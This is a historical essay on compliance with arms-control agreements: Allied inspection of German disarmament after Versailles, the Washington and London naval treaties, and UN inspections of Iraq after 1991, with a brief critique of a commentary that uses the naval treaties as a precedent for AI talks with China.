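The Allies disagreed from the start about why Germany missed its deadlines. An attempted coup and an uprising in the Ruhr had disrupted disarmament in March 1920, and Lloyd George believed the German government was willing but unable to comply. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought the Germans were lying. When Foch's committee wanted to accuse Germany of "bad faith" that June, Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill". The heads of the commission's three sections also disagreed. Bingham blamed the internal chaos, while the fortifications section thought the Germans were delaying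 deliberately.

The harshest punishment came in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over Germany's failure to deliver reparations, not over its arms. The German government called for passive resistance and refused to cooperate with French or Belgian inspectors. Britain, which had stayed out of the occupation, would not inspect without its allies, and arms inspections stopped for nearly two years.

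The 1923 occupation failed as a way of enforcing disarmament. Because of it, the Allies lost their best source of information about German weapons. It also weakened the assurance that Germany would be safer if it complied, since foreign troops had marched in after Germany gave up most of its heavy weapons. Tanner writes that German leaders saw the disarmament terms as guaranteeing their vulnerability to armed coercion, and the occupation gave them an example.

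Withholding a reward worked better. The Allies were due to leave the northern zone of the Rhineland, around Cologne, on 10 January 1925, but they stayed, citing violations that the general inspection had found. In October Krupp began demolishing its large gun-making plants, and Germany sent the Allies a list of the demands it had met and those it would meet by mid-November. The last troops left the zone at the end of January 1926. The delay probably contributed to this progress, but France had also pulled out of the Ruhr in the summer of 1925, and Germany was negotiating the Locarno Pact, in which it accepted its western borders. Each evacuation also left the Allies with less to withhold.

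### What the Allies knew after the inspectors left

The military commission closed on 31 January 1927 with one dispute still open, over fortifications that Germany had been modernising on its eastern border. The Allies had wanted Germany to demolish 88 of the works, and Germany had offered 20. On 1 February they settled on 28, and individual Allied experts confirmed the demolition later that year.

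The League of Nations, which the peace settlement had created, now had sole charge of supervision. Article 213 (reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*) obliged Germany to assist any investigation that the League's Council ordered by majority vote. The Council had adopted a scheme for such investigations in 1924 but never conducted one.

Military attachés and spies took over the monitoring and learned a great deal. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, reported that the German ministry's telephone directory listed a "Generalstab" (general staff) section that was missing from the published army list. The attaché in Berlin estimated that in 1929 the German army had trained about 7,000 more men than the treaty allowed. Two years later the attaché, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, described anti-tank guns that the army passed off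 as wooden dummies. The barrels were wooden, but the shields, sights and most of the carriage were real, so a few hours' work would have turned them into weapons.

Burns and Urquidi conclude that these ordinary methods uncovered violations as reliably as the inspectors had. The comparison slightly overstates the attachés' effectiveness, because they were watching an army that inspectors had already reduced and surveyed. Until 1933, open German politics and a free press also helped the attachés.

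Neither Milne nor Marshall-Cornwall thought the violations dangerous yet, and later evidence supports their view. In 1931 the German army had ten tanks in operation and 70 aircraft. As late as March 1933 its commanders reported that they had enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland. In a study of German mobilisation plans cited by Burns and Urquidi, Berenice Carroll found that rearmament did not speed up significantly after the inspectors left.

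The Allied governments knew about Germany's violations and chose not to act. When Foch's committee protested about new ones, the British representative replied that only the League could now deal with them. Some of the complaints were trivial, such as one about officers who attended a ski championship in the demilitarised part of the Black Forest. Marshall-Cornwall wrote in his report that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions". Many British officials had also come to think the treaty unfair.

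By 1933 the evidence was more serious. On 4 August France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. The British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of it, but the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, put off replying for three months and then declined to examine it because doing so might cause embarrassment at the disarmament talks in Geneva. Better monitoring would not have changed this decision, since the British government already knew about the rearmament and Simon did not want to acknowledge it officially.

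### The promise in the preamble

The Geneva talks went back to the preamble to Part V of the treaty, which stated that Germany was disarming to make possible "the initiation of a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". The German delegation had tried to turn this into an obligation. According to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, it offered to accept the end of conscription if other states did the same within two years. The Allies set no date. They replied that they would open negotiations immediately but that success would depend largely on Germany keeping its commitments, so each side could excuse itself by pointing to what the other had not done.

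General disarmament never came. France wanted guarantees of its security first. Britain objected to the inspections that a general agreement would need, though it had helped to impose similar scrutiny on Germany for seven years. Its reason matches the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman quote a First Lord of the Admiralty who feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning Britain's depleted military stocks. He feared that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop trusting Britain's promise under the Locarno Pact to defend it.

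German governments used the unmet promise of general disarmament to demand equal treatment. In December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted that Germany should have equality of rights within a system that gave security to all, but they did not agree on any numbers. Adolf Hitler became chancellor the following month, and in October 1933 he took Germany out of the disarmament conference and announced its departure from the League. When he reintroduced conscription in March 1935, he presented it as a response to the other powers' failure to disarm.

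The Allies' failure to keep their promise to disarm came too late to explain German cheating, because Seeckt was planning to evade the treaty by 1920, before they had had any real chance to keep their word. Its effect on the states that had to enforce the treaty is easier to see. Burns and Urquidi doubt that the failure released Germany from its legal obligations, but they argue that it did much to prepare British and American opinion for Germany's renunciation of the terms. Tanner gives it even more weight, blaming the collapse of the settlement less on the imposed terms than on the League members' failure to disarm as well.

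### Resentment or the loss of enforcement?

Resentment alone does not explain German behaviour, because Germany destroyed most of its weapons in the early years, when resentment should have led to the worst violations. In those years, Germans commonly said that to be defenceless was to be without honour, and the sight of foreign officers inspecting barracks constantly reminded them of defeat. General Wilhelm Groener, a former defence minister, argued in 1933 that the ban on conscription had pushed young men into paramilitary groups such as the Nazis. The ban may have added recruits, but many such groups had formed in 1919, before the treaty took effect, and revolution was the more immediate cause.

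The loss of enforcement doesn't perfectly explain the timing either. The inspectors left in 1927 and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule, but the army stayed close to its limit for about three more years. The figures below, mostly from Burns and Urquidi, show when the army began to grow.

| Date | Change in Allied control or German policy | German army |
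|---|---|---|
| January 1927 | Inspectors withdraw | 100,000 |
| June 1930 | Occupation of the Rhineland ends | 100,000 |
| Late 1932 | Ministry orders a small expansion from April 1933 | 102,500 planned |
| October 1933 | Germany leaves the disarmament conference | 10,000–20,000 men added |
| Late 1933 | Hitler decides to treble the army | 300,000 planned |
| Summer 1934 | Secret expansion under way | about 170,000 |
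| March 1935 | Germany openly rejects the limits | 550,000 announced |
| March 1936 | German troops enter the Rhineland | |

The army had already ordered a modest increase before Hitler took office, so it would probably have grown somewhat under another government, but Hitler decided to treble it. According to Carroll, the restraints on Germany before 1933 included fear of sanctions, but also German law, ministers who did not want to endanger their foreign policy, and many Germans who approved of disarmament on moral or political grounds. Burns and Urquidi add the shortage of money after the depression of 1929. Hitler's government removed several of these restraints at once, and none of those it removed depended on the power gap between Germany and the Allies.

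Fear of punishment still shaped the timing of Hitler's open break with the treaty. The Saar, a valuable coal region on the French border, had been under League administration since the war, and its people voted in January 1935 to rejoin Germany. Until Germany regained it on 1 March, Hitler had reason to worry that an obvious violation would prompt France to seize it. He announced an air force on 9 March and conscription a week later. From then on, he preferred to exaggerate German strength.

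The German government, determined to rearm, had thus kept its violations secret while France could still easily punish it. Germany was also still much the weaker side when it stopped hiding them. In October 1933 General Maxime Weygand, the head of the French army, wanted to give the Germans a "fessee", or spanking, while his colleague General Maurice Gamelin was content to wait. Waiting favoured Germany, since every month of expansion made a French attack harder. Britain responded to Germany's announcements of March 1935 by agreeing to a larger German fleet that June. When German troops entered the Rhineland the following March, in breach of both Versailles and the Locarno Pact, France and Britain protested but did not use force.

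The loss of enforcement therefore explains the timing of the open break better than resentment does. But resentment helped to weaken enforcement, because German complaints persuaded many people in Britain that the terms were unjust, and it helped to bring to power a government that would exploit that weakness. It is harder to say what a more moderate government would have done with the same freedom. The only direct evidence comes from the years between the end of the occupation in 1930 and Hitler's appointment. Those were also the worst years of the depression, when any German government would have struggled to pay for a larger army.

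## The Washington and London naval treaties, 1922–1936

Unlike Germany at Versailles, the five powers that agreed to limit their navies in Washington on 6 February 1922 had all been on the winning side of the war, and they bargained for almost three months. The terms were still unequal. They mainly concerned capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), which most admirals then regarded as the decisive weapon at sea. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets the following ceilings, which each navy was to reach as it replaced its old ships.

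| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Share of American ceiling | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Under the Washington treaty, no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building one for ten years. Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but the treaty did not limit how many of these a navy could have. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set such limits for the United States, Britain and Japan. It also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

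The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed in 1922 not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, though it could strengthen Hawaii. Britain could not add to its defences at Hong Kong, but the freeze did not cover Singapore. Japan accepted the same limits on Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island chains near its home waters.

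### Why Japan accepted 60 per cent

Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 per cent of American strength because, by their rule, a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of that margin, while at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large.

But Japan could not afford a naval race. Its naval budget had risen nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to a 2022 article by Matthew Costlow, an American defence analyst. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation in Washington, had designed a plan for sixteen new capital ships but had already concluded that Japan would never complete it. When he asked the admirals in Tokyo, they answered that 70 per cent was "absolutely mandatory" but that the conference had to succeed, because Japan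 could not compete with the United States in numbers. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, an American naval assessment reprinted by Teaching American History, suggested that less naval competition might save Japan from ruin or from going to war early to justify the expense.

The ratio was also generous to Japan by one measure. Japan began the talks with 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States and 18 per cent of its economic output, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. A ceiling of 60 per cent therefore roughly preserved the existing balance and held back the United States, which could have built far more. Katō told his colleagues that keeping the Americans "tied down" to the ratio would be to Japan's advantage.

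Japan accepted the lower figure in return for the freeze on fortifications. Without strong bases at Guam or in the Philippines, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan in the first months of a war. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. It adds that US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes gave up little, since he rightly expected Congress to refuse to fund such bases in peacetime.

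Codebreaking also gave Hughes an advantage that the Japanese did not know about. NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* describes how Yardley's codebreakers in New York read a telegram of 28 November 1921 in which Tokyo authorised its delegates to accept 60 per cent if pressed. They had translated it by 2 December, Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. The historian John Ferris doubts that this decided the outcome. In a commentary published with Webster, in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, he notes that the United States was in a strong bargaining position anyway and that the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's fallback figure. Codebreaking probably made Hughes more confident about holding out, but Japan's weakness in an arms race had already led Tokyo to authorise the concession.

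### Who kept the limits

The treaty had no inspectors and no penalties, so the prospect of a renewed arms race was almost the only deterrent to cheating. If weaker states comply better, the smaller navies should have had better compliance records than the larger ones.

The limits on battleships largely held. The parties scrapped ships, abandoned those under construction and kept to their totals until the 1930s. France and Italy could have started new battleships in 1927 and 1929, but neither did. The clearest breach was by Italy, which in October 1934 began two Littorio-class battleships. It declared them at 35,000 tons, but they came to more than 40,000.

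Cruisers were a different matter. Japan and Italy both built ships that exceeded the limit or their declared weight.

| Ship or class | Party | Limit or declared weight (tons) | Approximate actual weight (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachi, heavy cruiser | Japan | 10,000 | 11,250 | 12.5% |
| Mogami class, light cruisers | Japan | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| Zara class, heavy cruisers | Italy | 10,000 | over 11,000 | over 10% |
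| Littorio class, battleships | Italy | 35,000 | over 40,000 | over 14% |
| Lexington and Saratoga, aircraft carriers | United States | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |

The figure for the Nachi comes from the naval history site Weapons and Warfare, not a strong source. It reports that the Japanese naval staff added torpedo tubes and crew quarters to a design already at the limit, knowing the ships would exceed it. The figures for the Mogami class come from Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser*. The understatement of the Mogamis' weight mattered more, because the 1930 treaty limited the total weight of each navy's light cruisers. Four ships, each 2,500 tons over its declared weight, gave Japan about 10,000 undeclared tons, roughly a tenth of its allowance. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the ships' 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones.

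The stronger navies' compliance was also imperfect. The United States justified the extra weight of the Lexington and Saratoga by a clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. This was a generous reading of the clause, since the United States was rebuilding the two ships as a different type. A later estimate puts the British cruiser Kent at about 10,600 tons after refitting.

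Other governments knew little about the cruisers at the time. The 1922 treaty required each party to report the dimensions and weight of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers built for its own fleet. The Admiralty, which led the British navy, told the cabinet in 1932 that only large excesses would be "readily detected" without inspection, and Coe and Vaynman note that the Admiralty regarded small excesses as marginal. Governments sometimes learned of an excess by chance. In 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser Gorizia into dry dock at Gibraltar, where British officers could see that it was well over the limit.

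So the weaker parties broke more rules, and by larger margins, mostly where a violation was hard to see. But a navy with fewer ships has more reason to put extra fighting power into each one, and the limits hardly constrained the United States. Ferris estimates that by 1930 American reluctance to spend had moved the real ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan from 5:5:3 to almost 5:4.5:3. Japan's fleet was then about two-thirds the size of the American one, close to the 70 per cent it had failed to get in 1922. Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, also writes in a 2021 paper for the think tank CSBA that the United States never built up to its allowance. The better American record is therefore weak evidence that strong states are more honest.

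### Why ships, but not aircraft or armies

The British and Americans thought they could monitor battleships without the owner's help. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and thousands of people worked on it. The Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" whenever a rival began one, and a French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a keel without the world knowing. Other states would have time to respond before the ship was ready. Coe and Vaynman conclude that an agreement on battleships could therefore rely on spies and newspapers for monitoring.

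Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because they depended on things every modern country had. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. British officials observed that conscription gave France an unlimited supply of trained mechanics to draft into its air force, so counting the air force in peacetime would reveal little about its strength in war. At Washington, the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft for much the same reason.

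Inspectors might have solved this, as they partly had in Germany, but Britain would not expose its depleted stocks, and the United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman mention an alternative, a ban on making any motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been easy to check, but the cost to the economy would have been enormous.

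Edelman gives a political explanation for the failure to limit armies. France wanted a binding promise of protection, which the United States would not give after the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. This helps explain French policy, since a protected France could have accepted more risk of German cheating. It explains less well why the United States dismissed limits on aircraft in 1921, or why Britain resisted inspection throughout. The difficulty of monitoring seems to have been the more general obstacle, and France's insecurity made it worse.

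### The revolt in the Japanese navy

Katō Kanji, a senior naval officer in the Washington delegation and no relation to the navy minister, never accepted the ratio. Costlow reports that on the day Japan agreed to it, a witness saw him shouting, with tears in his eyes, that war with America had begun and that Japan would get its revenge.

A faction came to share his anger. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes growing opposition during the 1920s, particularly among officers on the Naval General Staff, which planned operations. The Navy Ministry, which ran the service and its budget, mostly supported the treaty. The split came from a disagreement about the navy's purpose. The officers who backed the treaty wanted a fleet strong enough to deter an American attack. They doubted that even 70 per cent would bring victory over a country with so much industry, and they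 expected an open race to leave Japan with a worse ratio. Their opponents thought that the navy existed to fight the United States, and believed that Japan could reach 70 per cent by building if the talks failed.

Japan and the United States clashed openly at the 1930 London conference, where Japan demanded 70 per cent of American strength in cruisers and destroyers and the Americans offered 60. On 8 February the Navy Ministry cabled its delegation that if the other side gave Japan's demands no consideration, Japan must regard this as "an insult". Rear Admiral Hori, who wrote the cable, favoured naval limits, so its language may show how much pressure the treaty's supporters were under to win concessions. Under the compromise of 13 March, Japan accepted 60 per cent in heavy cruisers but received 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. Its overall ratio across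 all these classes was 69.75 per cent. The United States also agreed to delay three of its eighteen heavy cruisers, which gave Japan almost 70 per cent in that class too until the treaty expired.

Japan had thus obtained nearly everything it had asked for in numbers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who wanted to avoid the cost of a naval race, overrode the admirals and accepted the terms on 1 April. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, tried to appeal to the emperor. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* explains that the dispute then became constitutional, as the navy claimed the government had infringed the emperor's right of supreme command. A young nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station in November 1930, and he died of the wound the following August.

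In 1931 Yardley, whose bureau had closed, published a book revealing that the Americans had read Japan's telegrams ten years earlier. Ferris thinks the disclosure helped discredit the Washington treaty and cast doubt on the competence and patriotism of the Japanese who had negotiated it. That autumn the Japanese army seized Manchuria. Opposing the treaties did not protect politicians either. Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had led the opposition party's attack on the London treaty, became prime minister in December 1931, and young naval officers murdered him five months later.

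The Japanese navy's leaders had meanwhile lost control of the public argument, according to *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity. Since 1922, sympathetic journalists had argued each faction's case. From the middle of 1933 the navy campaigned in its own name, and over the next year the navy minister forced most of the officers who had supported the treaties into retirement. In December 1934 Japan gave the minimum two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, so the treaty would expire on the earliest possible date, 31 December 1936. At another conference in London, Japan demanded the same upper limit for every navy. The other powers refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

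### Status or the strategic balance?

One explanation for Japan's exit is that an unequal ratio humiliated a power that wanted recognition as an equal. Much of the evidence fits this, as Steven Ward's theory of status would predict. Katō Kanji's reaction came long before the ratio had any military effect. Opponents attacked the 1930 compromise even though it gave Japan almost the fleet it had asked for. By 1935 Japan was demanding equality, though its own planning rule did not require it and its shipyards could not have achieved it in a race with the United States.

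The other explanation is that the ratio became less favourable to Japan. While Congress paid for few ships, Japan's nominal 60 per cent of American strength was about two-thirds in practice. In March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the treaty limits, so Japan's relative strength would fall under the rules if it stayed in. War with the United States was also more likely after Japan seized Manchuria. John Maurer, a naval historian whom Costlow quotes, adds that the slow start of British and American rearmament tempted Japanese leaders to think that they could build a fleet to rival both navies.

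Status seems to explain better who won the argument in Tokyo, while strategy seems to explain better why Japan left when it did. Resentment over status was as strong in 1922 as in 1934, so it cannot explain why Japan waited twelve years. But the retired officers had answered the strategic case all along by arguing that a naval race would put Japan further behind. The demand for equality is poor evidence for either explanation, since Japan may have expected a refusal.

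Japan was still much the poorer country when it left the treaty system, which is awkward for the claim that weaker states comply better. Weakness had restrained it in 1922 and 1930 because the men in charge believed Japan would lose an arms race. When officers who did not believe this took over, the same weakness restrained it much less.

### Germany's 35 per cent

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935 is a clearer example of inequality without humiliation. Hitler himself proposed limiting Germany's surface fleet to 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies, a much lower ratio than the one that enraged Japanese admirals. Germany could have 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage and claimed the right to build up to equality. Germany also gained from the agreement, because Britain accepted a fleet that the Treaty of Versailles forbade.

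The agreement lasted less than four years. Hitler denounced it on 28 April 1939, complaining that Britain's guarantee to Poland had destroyed its basis. Until then the surface limit had permitted roughly what Germany could build, an example of the selection effect. Hitler could have kept to the limit for some years with little sacrifice, since German shipyards were nowhere near reaching 35 per cent of British tonnage. Germany nevertheless cheated on the size of individual ships, declaring the battleship Bismarck, begun in 1936, at 35,000 tons when the real figure was nearly 42,000. Choosing the ratio freely removed Germany's grievance about status but gave it no lasting reason to comply.

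### The naval treaty as a warning about AI

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a 2026 commentary written a week before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, uses the Washington treaty to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. In its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, while the remaining signatories had organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The commentary concludes that the treaty favoured the party willing to defect, because compliance was hard to verify and a defector had little to lose.

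The dates don't support this version. Japan gave notice in 1934, but the treaty bound it until the end of 1936, and it began the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, only in November 1937. The treaty expired for everybody at the same time, so the others were not left bound by promises that Japan had escaped. Britain, the United States and France chose to accept new limits in a London treaty of March 1936. They prepared for Japan's absence by limiting battleship guns to 14 inches unless one of the Washington signatories stayed out, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. In 1938 the three powers raised the limit on a battleship's size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

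Verification does not explain Japan's exit, which everyone could see coming two years ahead. The hidden violations were in the cruisers, which the commentary does not mention and which would have supported its argument better. But cheating added only a tenth or a quarter to the tonnage of some ships, which did not overturn the naval balance.

R Street has a stronger case on how slowly the other powers responded. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, write that the treaties kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. Costlow points out that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap, and some American leaders feared that building even to the permitted level would start a race. The delay mattered in September 1941, when a Japanese government paper argued for war soon because the American navy would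 overtake Japan's after the following autumn.

But the tonnage limits cannot have held back the U.S. Navy, which had not reached them. Congress had been unwilling to spend for other reasons too, including public opposition and, after 1929, the depression. Without any treaty, it might never have finished the large programme it approved in 1916, and Japan might have ended up with more than 60 per cent of American tonnage. The ceilings also pushed the United States towards aircraft carriers, which it later needed. As the U.S. Navy notes in its history of the treaty, most navies had little room left for battleships but plenty for carriers, and the rules let each navy convert two unfinished hulls into carriers. The United States built the Lexington and Saratoga under that rule.

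According to the commentary, AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. If so, the battleship limits are a poor precedent for an AI agreement that nobody could check, because rivals could see each other's battleships and the largest violations were hard to hide. The Washington treaty is more useful as a warning about what follows a lawful exit. Japan gave the other powers two years' notice, and they were slow to use that time.

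## Iraq under inspection, 1991–2003

Iraq accepted limits on its arms in April 1991 with a beaten army, an economy under embargo and no right to withdraw. An American-led coalition had just driven it out of Kuwait, which it had invaded the previous August. Japan, by contrast, could leave the naval treaties by giving two years' notice, and no foreign inspector ever measured its cruisers. In *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), a lecture based on Iraqi and United Nations records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares Iraq's position to Germany's after the First World War. She cites Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador who oversaw the drafting of Iraq's terms, as saying they gave it no sovereign right to resist.

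### The bargain in Resolution 687

The UN Security Council passed *Resolution 687* on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and two states abstaining. It required Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. Iraq also had to renounce nuclear weapons and the materials for them. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. The formal ceasefire took effect only when Iraq accepted the resolution, so refusing risked more war.

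A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, handled the nuclear work. UNSCOM could choose to inspect sites that Iraq had not declared, and both bodies were to keep monitoring Iraq afterwards.

The IAEA had inspected Iraq before the 1991 war but missed a large secret nuclear programme that breached the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Iraq had reason to hide the work well, because Israel had bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981 even though the reactor was under IAEA supervision. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had shown interest in a bomb before the raid, but the raid led him to conceal the programme. Reid Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*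 describes how he then gave it more resources, said that future plants would be underground, and told his scientists to avoid foreign suppliers who might alert intelligence services.

In return for disarming, Iraq was to get relief from the sanctions that had cut off nearly all its trade since August 1990. Before then, it had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Security Council had approved a fund to compensate victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The terms for lifting the ban on selling goods to Iraq were vaguer. The Council would review it every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which could include almost anything the government did.

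Neither ban would lapse by itself. Lifting them took a decision by the Council, so the United States could use its veto, which normally protects states from punishment, to keep the bans in place indefinitely. The resolution also described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of such weapons, but it set no date for that goal, just as Versailles had set none for general disarmament.

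### Hiding the weapons, then destroying them in secret

Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, oversaw the weapons programmes and shaped Iraq's first response to inspections. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the scientists advised him to declare everything, since inspectors with free access could hardly miss programmes with thousands of employees. Kamil decided to declare only what foreigners already knew. Iraq could not deny having missiles and chemical weapons, because it had used them against Iran in the 1980s. It hid its biological weapons and much of the nuclear work. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the research on centrifuges (machines for enriching uranium), recalled that Saddam at first ordered the work to resume.

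Within weeks, inspectors found evidence that Iraq was hiding a nuclear weapons programme. A team led by David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment that had no other use. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis an excuse by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution. They denied that any programme existed, then admitted it a few days later. In September, Iraqi guards held inspectors in a car park to stop them leaving with nuclear documents. At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on the design of a bomb, Kay's team told the government that it would lose the site unless it explained it better, and Saddam let the team demolish its eight buildings.

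War on the Rocks recounts that in the summer of 1991 Saddam ordered the destruction of his remaining banned weapons without keeping records that could prove it. Iraqi crews burned the weapons, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground. The resolution required Iraq to hand the weapons over for supervised destruction, so Iraq violated it even though it destroyed them. Several officials later said independently that they had feared an attack if Iraq admitted to weapons nobody else knew about.

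Iraq had destroyed the evidence that would have cleared it. This caused trouble for the next twelve years because UNSCOM compared what Iraq had bought or made with what it could show it had used, surrendered or destroyed. The inspectors in Germany had also lacked a reliable starting figure, but mostly because of the chaos after the war.

By its own count, UNSCOM nevertheless supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents and over 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make them. It eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied. Braut-Hegghammer says that as early as 1992, UN inspectors privately told the US and British governments that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the only task left was to account for them.

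In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to preserve its options, and only secondarily because it feared exposure of its past. That was reasonable at the time, since Iraq kept missile parts hidden until late 1991 to rebuild its force. But the agency never seriously revisited the judgement as Iraq's behaviour changed.

Iraq's leaders had expected the inspections to last months. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had surrendered everything and received "not even a piece of bread". He kept making concessions anyway. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years as a breach of its sovereignty, and hoped that the Council would lift sanctions at once. France and Russia wanted to ease them in steps to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament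 first. In October 1994 Saddam moved some of his best troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for sanctions relief. The Council did not grant it, and he withdrew the troops.

### Hussein Kamil's defection

By the spring of 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Saddam's advisers argued over how to respond. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it so that France and Russia could argue for Iraq in the Council. Kamil warned that one new admission would reopen every file, because earlier declarations had disguised the biological work as part of the chemical programme. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. This compromise was implausible, but some members of the Council were discussing sanctions relief.

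Kamil fled to Jordan on 7 August after quarrelling with Saddam's relatives, and talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Within a week Iraqi officials had listed everything he knew and whether Iraq had declared it. Iraq then admitted to having biological warheads for its Scuds, a crash programme begun in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb in six months, and a smuggling network in Europe. To make Kamil appear solely responsible, officials packed documents, microfiches and videotapes into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm. On 18 August a security officer hinted that the inspectors should look there.

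A later CIA review concluded that the handover of documents at the farm was a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, however, the handover revealed weapons that inspectors had never suspected, and Western governments decided that Iraq was even better at hiding things than they had thought. Kamil also told his UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which was essentially true, but his statement shaped opinion less than the boxes of documents did.

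### Palaces, spies and the end of UNSCOM

After the defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its programmes. The investigation led to the Special Security Organisation, which had hidden weapons material and also protected Saddam. It also led to his many palaces, which were large enough to hold a laboratory. Anyone who inspected the palaces would learn how his bodyguards worked and where he might sleep.

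During the inspections, the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. Coe and Vaynman describe a covert campaign to support his domestic opponents, some of whom plotted coups and assassinations. The CIA placed its people in inspection teams and reportedly used inspectors' visits to contact plotters. In January 1999 American officials told newspapers that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM and had used one of its teams to plant listening devices. Iraq had been eavesdropping on the inspectors' telephone calls and faxes, and by early 1998 it knew that they were working with Israeli intelligence. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, devotes a chapter of his memoir, *Iraq Disarmed* (2023), to that cooperation.

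The UN tried to make these inspections safer for Iraq. In June 1996 UNSCOM agreed to limit the number of inspectors who went into sensitive sites first. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. Neither arrangement ended the dispute for long, and between June 1996 and November 1998 the Security Council passed five resolutions demanding Iraqi cooperation.

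Meanwhile American officials made it plain that disarmament might not bring sanctions relief. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, called for a new Iraqi government and rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Her position contradicted the bargain in Resolution 687. The administration had little political room to change course, because Congress would have attacked any large easing of sanctions. Ekéus later said that his strategy depended on a credible promise to lift sanctions, and that American leaders could not risk making one.

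Saddam told his advisers more than once that the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. In October Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made the overthrow of Saddam's government American policy. In November, under threat of attack, Saddam promised to cooperate again, then broke the promise. The inspectors withdrew on 16 December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq did not let them return for almost four years.

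### The inspectors return

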